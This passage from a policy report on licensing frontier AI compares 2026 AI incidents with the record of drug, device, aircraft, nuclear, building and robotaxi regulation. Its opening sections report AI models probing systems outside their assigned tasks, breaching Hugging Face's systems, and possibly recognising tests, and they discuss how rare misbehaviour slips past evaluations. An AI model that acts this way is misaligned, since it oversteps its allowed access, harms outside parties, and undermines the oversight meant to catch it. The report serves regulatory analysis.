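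Measuring compute would probably not have singled out the prototype either. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. The two models played very different parts in the same breach, though one incident can't show how much of the difference came from training.

The cases support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a covered company's duties should extend to its internal conduct. A duty to contain experimental models would have applied to the prototype whether or not anyone planned to sell it. The law could impose such a duty whichever trigger it used.

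Whether the law should also consider how a company organises its safety work depends partly on what caused the Hugging Face breach, which is disputed. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who calls the breach the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If Bonta is right, a regulator could learn a lot by comparing how companies supervise their tests. The comparison would reveal less if OpenAI is right, because the companies would all have similar weaknesses. Anthropic's three-month delay fits OpenAI's view better, but OpenAI had several alerts to act on and Anthropic apparently had none.

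### What tests of the models would have identified

A hacking test with a high pass mark would have flagged the Hugging Face prototype, which found previously unknown flaws by itself. It could easily have missed the models in Anthropic's cases, which exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. In those cases the danger came mostly from the models' assumptions about their situation and whether they stopped when there was reason to doubt those assumptions. A regulator would need to test the models' behaviour to detect this danger.

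OpenAI's prototype had behaved in ways that a test could have detected. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI knew by then what to look for, so the same search in May might have been less successful. Still, the finding supports testing during training more than it supports a single examination at the end.

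How often a test reveals such behaviour depends heavily on its design. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and at that rate a tester who made 300 runs would have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The 10 runs out of 122 in AISI's tests are about one in 12, and at that rate a tester who made ten runs would still have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AISI's rate is about 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the tasks and the opportunities to reach real systems differed, and Mythos 5 appears in both sets, so the ratio does not show that the models AISI tested were 2,000 times as dangerous.

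### The cases nobody has counted

These cases are a poor sample of what went wrong in 2026 because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, mostly at large companies that investigated themselves. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleged that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If so, the public record included at most about a third of OpenAI's losses of control. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

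The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the "full universe of incidents known to the company" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may prove trivial, but there are so many more of them than on the public list that even a small share of serious ones would substantially raise the number of known serious incidents.

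The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Suppose two developers each have six serious incidents in their records. One checks every run and reports all six. The other checks a random 5% of its runs and has about a 74% chance of finding none. A regulator who judged them on reported incidents would probably trust the second more, though their records are equally bad. If the regulator also withdrew licences over such reports, developers would have a reason to check less, so the law would have to require them to search, as in the safety rules Coglianese and Lazer studied.

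The absence of small developers from the table is equally hard to interpret. They may have fewer accidents because they run fewer agents, or they may lack the staff to discover the accidents they have. Either way, the table can't show that developers with more revenue pose more danger. It also leaves out comparable models that caused no trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate how many safe systems a given rule would have stopped.

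Outside investigators can correct only some of this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. The scope excluded the warnings in May and OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, so the account of the missed signals comes mainly from OpenAI. METR also disclosed a conflict that any invited investigator has. Its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this risk influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

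METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, preceded by narrower ones to establish the basic facts. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material. An investigator who must agree in advance which models to examine is unlikely to find an incident that the company doesn't know about.

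## What older licensing systems caught and missed

The accidents of 2026 are too few, and companies reported them too unevenly, to show whether rules based on categories or on tests would have stopped more of the dangerous models. Older licensing systems have much longer records. In the United States, most medical devices reach the market because they resemble earlier ones, and a few because they did well in clinical trials, so researchers can compare what later went wrong in each group. Diesel cars and an Ohio nuclear reactor are examples of a different problem, in which a product meets the official standard but fails in a way the standard does not measure.

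### Two routes for medical devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires its maker to provide reasonable assurance, through a clinical trial, that it is safe and effective. A class II device typically needs only 510(k) clearance, which requires its maker to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale (the predicate). Laboratory bench tests and a technical description are often enough to show this. A device's class therefore determines how much evidence the FDA sees about the device itself.

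*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval (PMA), and 8 had been exempt from review. The study concluded that the process needed reform.

Far more devices are cleared by equivalence than approved through the PMA route, so these shares alone don't show which route is more dangerous. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, cites official figures for 2003 to 2007. The FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 510(k) submissions for lower-risk devices and approved 78% of 217 original PMA applications. That is about 11,900 devices against 169, or 70 to 1, while the ratio of serious recalls was only about 4 to 1. Serious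 recalls were therefore roughly 18 times as common per device on the PMA route. This estimate is crude because many of the recalled devices may have reached the market before 2003.

Dubin and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They tracked every device that reached the market by either route between 2008 and 2017, following each until the end of 2019 and allowing for how long it had been on sale. The table lists class I recalls separately. These are the most serious recalls, which Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) defines by a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. They should not be confused with class I devices, which are the lowest-risk class.

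| | 510(k) clearance | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time after launch, a PMA device was about 7.3 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first class I recall (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1).

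This doesn't mean clinical trials make devices more dangerous. The FDA sends the riskiest devices to PMA and often requires further studies after approval, which can reveal more faults. For example, life-supporting devices might have a 10% chance of a serious recall without trials and 5% with them, while simple devices have a 1% chance without trials. Trials would then halve the risk for life-supporting devices, but the tested devices would still have five times the serious recall rate of the untested ones.

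Recall figures also leave out the roughly 48 of 217 PMA applications that the FDA did not approve, so they can't show how much harm the agency prevented by refusing devices.

The FDA did not always follow its own categories. The 2011 study included 80 devices cleared through 510(k), of which 13 were class III and should normally have gone through PMA. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k), more than the roughly 169 original applications it approved through PMA. Some of the failures that critics attribute to the easier route therefore came from exceptions to the category rule. According to the systematic review, PMA trials might have been too small to detect those faults anyway.

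### Tested and untested devices on the same route

It is fairer to compare devices that took the same route but had different amounts of testing. Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States go through 510(k), and some makers run clinical studies even though the route doesn't require them. Most of these devices are for radiology and have little in common with a general-purpose model.

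*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled medical devices. Recalls affected 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical study (2.6%) and 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%). Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and both uncertainty ranges extended above 12%.

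*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger association among 950 devices, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation. Both studies started from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, so they are not independent confirmations. The association may also arise because careful companies both run more studies and build better devices.

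Lee and colleagues also provide rare evidence on a criterion based on the developer. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch early may explain this. But these companies may also sell more units, and faults are more likely to surface in widely used devices. Either way, a regulator with limited staff might reasonably start with publicly traded companies, though it couldn't conclude that their designs were worse.

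Even devices that pass clinical trials often go wrong later. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, studied devices that the FDA approved through its premarket approval (PMA) pathway from 2014 to 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 68 of the 193 devices (35%) had a serious recall by July 2025 and that 20 (10%) had a class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. Most of the recalls had causes that existed before launch, such as a design fault, so a better or longer trial might often have found the problem.

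The quality of the trial did seem to matter. Class I recalls affected 33% of devices whose main trial had no control group, compared with 6% of those whose trial had a concurrent control group. But most other features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls. Class I recalls were more common among life-supporting devices than other PMA devices (23% against 4.5%), which is further evidence that a device's purpose strongly affects its recall rate, whatever its regulatory route.

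### Approval by resemblance

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that clearance by equivalence shows only that a new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, the older device it is compared with. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be dangerous in the same way. Trials of the new device could correct this weakness.

The FDA's rules allow a maker to cite a predicate that has had a class I recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in *JAMA*, examined 156 devices that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as a matched group to have a class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).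 Some of the excess may come from types of device that are hard to make safe, although matching should have reduced this effect.

The other *JAMA* study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), was broader and more exploratory. According to MedTech Dive, it covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and also linked features of the 510(k) submissions to recalls. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites an estimate that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate with a recall still in progress. Dubin and colleagues counted an average of 2,825 clearances a year, so 4.3% would be about 120 devices annually.

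A similar problem can arise after a full trial. The maker of an approved PMA device can change it by filing a supplement, often with weak clinical data or none. A change made through a supplement led to a recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implant to the heart. Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA’s approval process puts the safety of heart patients* reports that high-risk devices are much more likely to be recalled if the FDA has accepted modifications to them. HealthDay's *Before and After Market Testing Rare for Cardiovascular Devices* describes 157 heart devices with class I recalls, 45 of them from the PMA route. Only 30 of the 157 had been through clinical testing before sale, so at least 15 of the PMA devices had not.

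Supplements also make it hard to say how safe the PMA route is. An earlier study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and put the chance of a class I recall at 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 original devices over ten years and put it at about 6%. They suspect the earlier researchers counted supplements as separate devices. The apparent recall rate can thus change more than tenfold depending on what counts as a separate device.

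Developers release new models so often that an AI regulator would be tempted to approve them because they resemble models it has already approved. GPT-6.1 Astra might have looked equivalent to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but OpenAI shelved the newer model after running its own tests. Resemblance could still help a regulator choose which tests to repeat. If the earlier model has caused an incident, the regulator should test its successor for the same fault instead of treating the earlier approval as evidence of safety.

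### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

A diesel car can pass an emissions test and still pollute heavily on the road. The American laboratory test puts the car on rollers and runs it through a fixed schedule of speeds, which manufacturers know in advance.

The investigation that exposed the problem was meant to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible. Diesel cars in Europe were emitting more nitrogen oxides on the road than expected, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States. It asked for bids in November 2012, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that carried out the work.

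Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally stayed within the limit, except on hilly roads. In the laboratory, the first two had emitted about half the limit or less, so the first emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. Cold engines didn't explain the difference, because the road tests started with warm engines, which usually pollute less.

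The two cars were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed. In September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university submitted its report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that the company had used a "defeat device", which weakens a car's pollution controls outside the test.

High emissions on the road were not proof of cheating. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) quotes Carder as saying that the United States had no on-road standard for such cars and that a three- or fourfold difference from laboratory results would not be surprising. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder found high emissions from other manufacturers' vehicles too, measuring 4 to 8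 times the standard from Jeeps and up to about 25 times from a Ram truck. A regulator who finds such a difference has good reason to investigate, but still has to establish the cause.

The EU was preparing a better test before the Volkswagen admission. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars and noted that a European Commission working group was already adding on-road measurement to type approval, which a car model needs before it can go on sale. The new procedure began in 2017. In a later analysis of diesels built before then, ICCT found nitrogen oxide levels it considered suspicious in 77 to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. Levels above its thresholds indicate that a defeat device is likely, but do not prove it.

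European regulators kept performance as the pass criterion but made the test more like ordinary driving. An AI regulator could likewise make tests of a model's behaviour more like ordinary use by drawing on developers' logs of customers' work. This would be especially useful if the model can recognise a test. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities are much riskier, because a road test does little harm beyond that of normal driving, while a model that attacks real networks can hurt outsiders, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

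### A reactor with good scores

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors and keeps inspectors at every plant. In April 2000 it began combining their findings with figures the operators reported, such as coolant leakage and unplanned changes in power, and grading the results from green (acceptable) to red. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had received only green grades.

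In March 2002, during a shutdown, the operator found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes and corroded the six-inch steel down to a thin inner lining, which had started to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. In a preliminary estimate, the NRC said the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

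One reason for the good grades was that the leakage limit was far too high to reveal this problem. It allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, while the operator later estimated the leak that caused the cavity at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The plant's total unidentified leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, a large increase for that plant but still well within the limit.

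Staff also had to clean acid deposits from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, having seldom cleaned them before. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged, and some contained rust. NRC inspectors knew of several of these signs but didn't understand their importance. The agency inspected the plant less because it regarded the operator as a good performer. The agency's grades did not directly measure safety culture, and it found only after the discovery that the operator had put production ahead of safety.

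A crude classification was better than the grades at identifying the risk of cracked tubes at Davis-Besse. In spring 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found large cracks in the same kind of tube. The NRC and the industry then sorted 69 reactors by whether they already had cracks and how closely their operating time and temperature resembled Oconee's. They put 12 reactors, including Davis-Besse, in the two groups of greatest concern. Davis-Besse did have cracked tubes, despite its green grades. Nobody expected the cavity, and it took a physical inspection to find it.

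The NRC asked for inspections by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until spring. The agency drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a February date. It believed it needed more direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but it couldn't get that proof while the reactor was running. Officials could face the same difficulty before a judge under Anthropic's draft bill.

NRC (2004) complained that the auditors' draft lacked balance. The agency said that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information, and that monitoring early signs of poor management would involve it in running the plants. The objection is partly reasonable, since the NRC oversaw 104 reactors with about 2,900 employees. But the auditors had asked it to look for changes in how operators approached safety, which is a much smaller task than running the plants. Evidence from one plant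 can't show how often green grades were wrong, because nobody searched every other green plant for hidden damage.

### How far these records apply to AI

Researchers can get useful statistics on medical devices because there are so many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the serious recall rate from 5% to 2.5%, they would need about 900 products on each of two licensing routes. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is only 165 AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if a government assigned models to two routes at random, it would probably have to change the rules before it could tell which route worked better.

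Products in older licensed fields change less than AI systems do. Even so, modifications to medical devices caused problems and made failure rates hard to calculate. Carpenter and Ezell's concern about products that keep changing therefore applies even more strongly to AI. An AI licence would need to record which version and tools the approval covers. Otherwise, a regulator would learn little from later incidents about the tests the model passed.

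Known harms are easier to count, but inspectors can still fail to recognise them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. An AI regulator could already count confirmed break-ins, but waiting for a record of pandemics started with a model's help would defeat the purpose of licensing.

Device regulators can also tolerate some mistakes because they can correct them after launch. Manufacturers voluntarily started between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stanford Law School. If faults in AI models took 2.6 years to appear, as they did in the PMA devices, customers would probably have switched to newer models several times before a developer withdrew the faulty one. Nobody can recall open weights, so a test that misses as much as a typical device trial would be a much weaker basis for allowing their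 release.

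## How older licensing systems changed after accidents

Device trials and reactor inspections missed faults that were found only later. When such a fault kills people or costs a lot of money, governments usually rewrite the rules. They can change who needs permission, what an applicant has to show, or who checks the evidence. American drug law, aircraft certification, New Zealand's building law and California's permits for driverless taxis have all changed this way, though not all in the same direction.

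### American medicines

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, without testing the product. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents*, counts 105, while the FDA's *Promoting Safe Effective Drugs 100 Years* gives 107. No law required toxicity testing. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company had broken the law only by calling the medicine an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol. The FDA relied on that mislabelling to seize the remaining stock.

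A stronger law was already before Congress. The FDA had asked for one in 1933, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that by 1937 most of the arguments were over but the bill had stalled. Congress passed it in 1938. According to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the public outcry pushed the bill through and reshaped its drug provisions. A manufacturer now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not act within a set time, the application took effect automatically, so a slow review favoured the manufacturer. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, or more than 500 a year.

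The next revision followed a disaster that the 1938 law had largely kept out of the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. A company applied to sell it in America in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety until news of the defects arrived. This is good evidence that the safety review worked, but we can learn little about how often it worked from one case that depended heavily on one reviewer. The review didn't stop the company from giving samples to doctors as part of its trials.

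The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have stopped it. Much of the law came from hearings Senator Estes Kefauver had held, and the thalidomide disaster helped him get it passed. Other parts of the law addressed the near miss more closely by tightening control over drug trials and ending automatic approval, so a company could no longer start selling a drug because the FDA had missed its review deadline.

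Congress also applied the new standard to old products. The FDA had to assess whether drugs that had entered the market since 1938 were effective, including some sold legally for more than 20 years. The review covered about 3,400 products and took decades. By 1984 the agency had found nearly a third of them ineffective. Without the review, makers could have kept selling these drugs indefinitely, while any new competitor had to meet the higher standard.

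The higher standard also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. Even if Peltzman was right about the fall, its effect on patients depends on how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

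Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own employees confirm on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

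After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the model three days after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

Several inquiries followed, and congressional committees criticised the delegation of certification work. *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021) lists themes that the recommendations shared, including approaching certification "holistically" and paying more attention to how people interact with the aircraft. The holistic approach was especially relevant to the MAX because Boeing had certified it as a modification of an older 737. Certifying an aircraft this way has some of the same weaknesses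 as clearing a medical device because it resembles an earlier one.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large funding bill, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The Act returned some decisions from companies to the government. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the Act bars the FAA from delegating approval of key safety design features but still allows delegation on less critical matters. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA must also directly approve each employee who receives delegated authority and appoint safety advisers to work with them.

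Boeing pays the delegated employees, so Congress tried to protect them from pressure. A supervisor who harasses or threatens one of them can face a civil penalty, according to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid them to talk to FAA staff. The same problem arises with any private auditor paid by an AI developer, such as the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act.

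As well as making review more direct, the Act changed what manufacturers have to show. When they assess the safety of a flight-control system, they must consider how pilots would realistically respond to alerts, even if the aircraft is only a new version of an old one. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react correctly within seconds. Manufacturers must also adopt safety management systems that the FAA approves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

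Money is one reason delegation survived. The Act authorised $27 million a year for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers, software specialists and other experts. If each expert cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 135 people, far too few to take over the work of a manufacturer with thousands of engineers.

Congress later relaxed one of the new requirements. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX fleet.

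### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand's building law set rules about materials and methods until the Building Act 1991 replaced them with a performance-based code, which took effect on 1 January 1993. Under the new code, for example, a wall had to keep water out, but builders could choose how. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose of the change was to allow more innovation and efficiency.

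Many of them chose cladding with little or no drainage gap behind it, often over untreated timber frames. Water got in and the frames rotted, but an inspector could have signed off hundreds of similar houses before the first one visibly rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability. A much higher estimate, NZ$33 billion, assumes that 110,000 homes would cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace.

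The performance-based law worked badly partly because nobody could measure the required performance at the time of approval. A council can see that a new wall is dry, but has to guess whether it will still be dry in ten years. Coglianese and Lazer would expect a performance rule to fail in this situation. Earlier reviews blamed the law itself, according to Zuccollo and Hensen.

*Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* also describes how local authorities applied the code separately, and how information about failures did not reach the people who could have changed the rules or warned other councils. Reformers had also expected insurance and lawsuits to discourage bad building. Insurers can charge more for risks they understand, but nobody yet knew how the new combinations of materials would behave, so insurers could not price them correctly.

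In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), Peter May, a political scientist who in 2003 had analysed New Zealand's leaky-building failures, examines similar problems in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. He finds that when governments regulate for results or management systems instead of prescribing actions, gaps in accountability can undermine the rules and allow subtle forms of regulatory capture. In New Zealand, for example, the builder, designer, council and cladding manufacturer could each blame someone else for a leak.

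The government held an inquiry in 2002 and set up a service to help owners resolve their claims. It then replaced the old law with the Building Act 2004. The new Act kept a performance-based code but put more weight on who did the work and who checked it. Councils had to become accredited before they could approve building work, and the Act provided for licensing building practitioners who showed they were competent. Since 2012, only licensed practitioners have been allowed to carry out or supervise work critical to a home's structure or weathertightness.

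Licensing builders did not fix the houses that already leaked. Owners could claim against the companies responsible, but many of these had closed, which left councils and owners with much of the bill. It is also hard to tell how much the licences improved later houses, because New Zealand tightened its requirements for timber treatment and cladding during these years, and treated timber resists rot whether or not the builder has a licence.

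### Cruise and California's driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the taxi's software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. When the taxi started to move again, it had no record of having just run someone over. It also failed to detect her underneath, although her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. Even with the same software, a rule requiring a person to confirm that the car could move would have prevented the dragging.

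Cruise also did not volunteer that its car had dragged her. Contractors who assisted the taxis remotely seem to have known almost immediately, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. An outside inquiry that Cruise commissioned blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things.

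California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, found that two of Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update and later paid a $1.5 million penalty, as IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash* reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

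The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise suspension. The rules also opened the state to driverless lorries, so they were not purely a response to Cruise. A company must now test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For heavy vehicles, each phase lasts 500,000 miles.

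Driving these distances can reveal common faults but can't rule out rare ones, and the same is true of a few hundred test runs of an AI model. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause deaths at a lower rate. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver before the collision.

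The DMV therefore also wants a safety case, a document in which the company argues, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. To grant a commercial permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV considered requiring one particular safety standard but concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that no single standard covers automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used.

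The department also dropped a measure that had proved uninformative. Companies used to report every time a car's automated mode was turned off during testing, even when the test driver was only being cautious. A company could improve this figure by telling its drivers to intervene less. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and cars that get stuck.

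Officials also have more options after an incident. They can limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each vehicle. They can demand information about the incident, and require a quick reply if they suspect an imminent hazard. Officials may therefore respond faster to small problems, because they no longer have to choose between issuing a warning and suspending the whole permit.

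Companies that already have commercial permits face an easier transition than drug makers did after 1962. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a permit lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, and existing holders do not appear to have to reapply. A holder must submit a new safety case if it makes any of seven changes, such as entering a new area, adding a vehicle model or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, even though software failed in the Cruise collision. An AI licence with a similar list would let a developer retrain its model without seeking approval again.

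The DMV dropped some safeguards as it revised its drafts. An earlier draft would have required an exterior signal telling firefighters and police whether the vehicle was driving itself. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained that the department had accepted the industry's arguments and now required only an indicator inside the cabin. The final rules kept this weaker requirement, though they also require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds.

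### How the revisions compare

| Revision | Main change | Products already approved | Evidence that safety improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Manufacturers must show safety before sale | New requirement covered new drugs | FDA did not approve thalidomide |
| US drugs, 1962 | Proof of effectiveness; active approval | FDA reviewed drugs introduced since 1938 | FDA found nearly a third of reviewed products ineffective |
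| US aircraft, 2020 | More direct FAA review; less delegation on critical features | MAX grounded until Boeing modified it | Too few fatal accidents to tell |
| New Zealand buildings, 2004 | Licensed practitioners and accredited councils | Owners had to seek repairs or compensation | Hard to separate from new rules on materials |
| California driverless taxis, 2026 | Safety case, staged testing and graduated restrictions | Existing permits continue | Too early |

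The revisions went in different directions because the old systems had failed in different ways. In aviation, Congress decided that the FAA had trusted the manufacturer too much, so it moved important decisions to government staff. New Zealand had a sensible goal for its walls but couldn't verify in time whether they met it, so it began relying on people whose skills it could check. California required companies to explain why their cars were safe, in addition to driving them a minimum distance. None of these revisions used company size to determine when the rules applied.

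### Do accidents produce good rules?

Accidents help to get laws passed. According to the FDA's history of the 1938 Act, the Act was neither the first nor the last public health law that Congress passed only after a medical disaster. But the sulfanilamide deaths gave Congress a reason to pass a bill it had already spent years on. Kefauver's hearings provided similar groundwork in 1962. A legislature that has no good proposal ready when an accident happens will have to write one in a hurry or wait until public interest has faded.

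A common criticism is that new rules prevent only a repeat of the last accident, and the 737 MAX reforms partly fit it. They concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Rules about delegated design approval could not have caught this manufacturing fault, though the requirement for safety management systems was broad enough to cover such faults in principle. The drug law of 1938 did much better because Congress required evidence of safety for every new drug instead of only banning diethylene glycol. The FDA therefore had a reason to question a sedative that harmed people in a completely different way.

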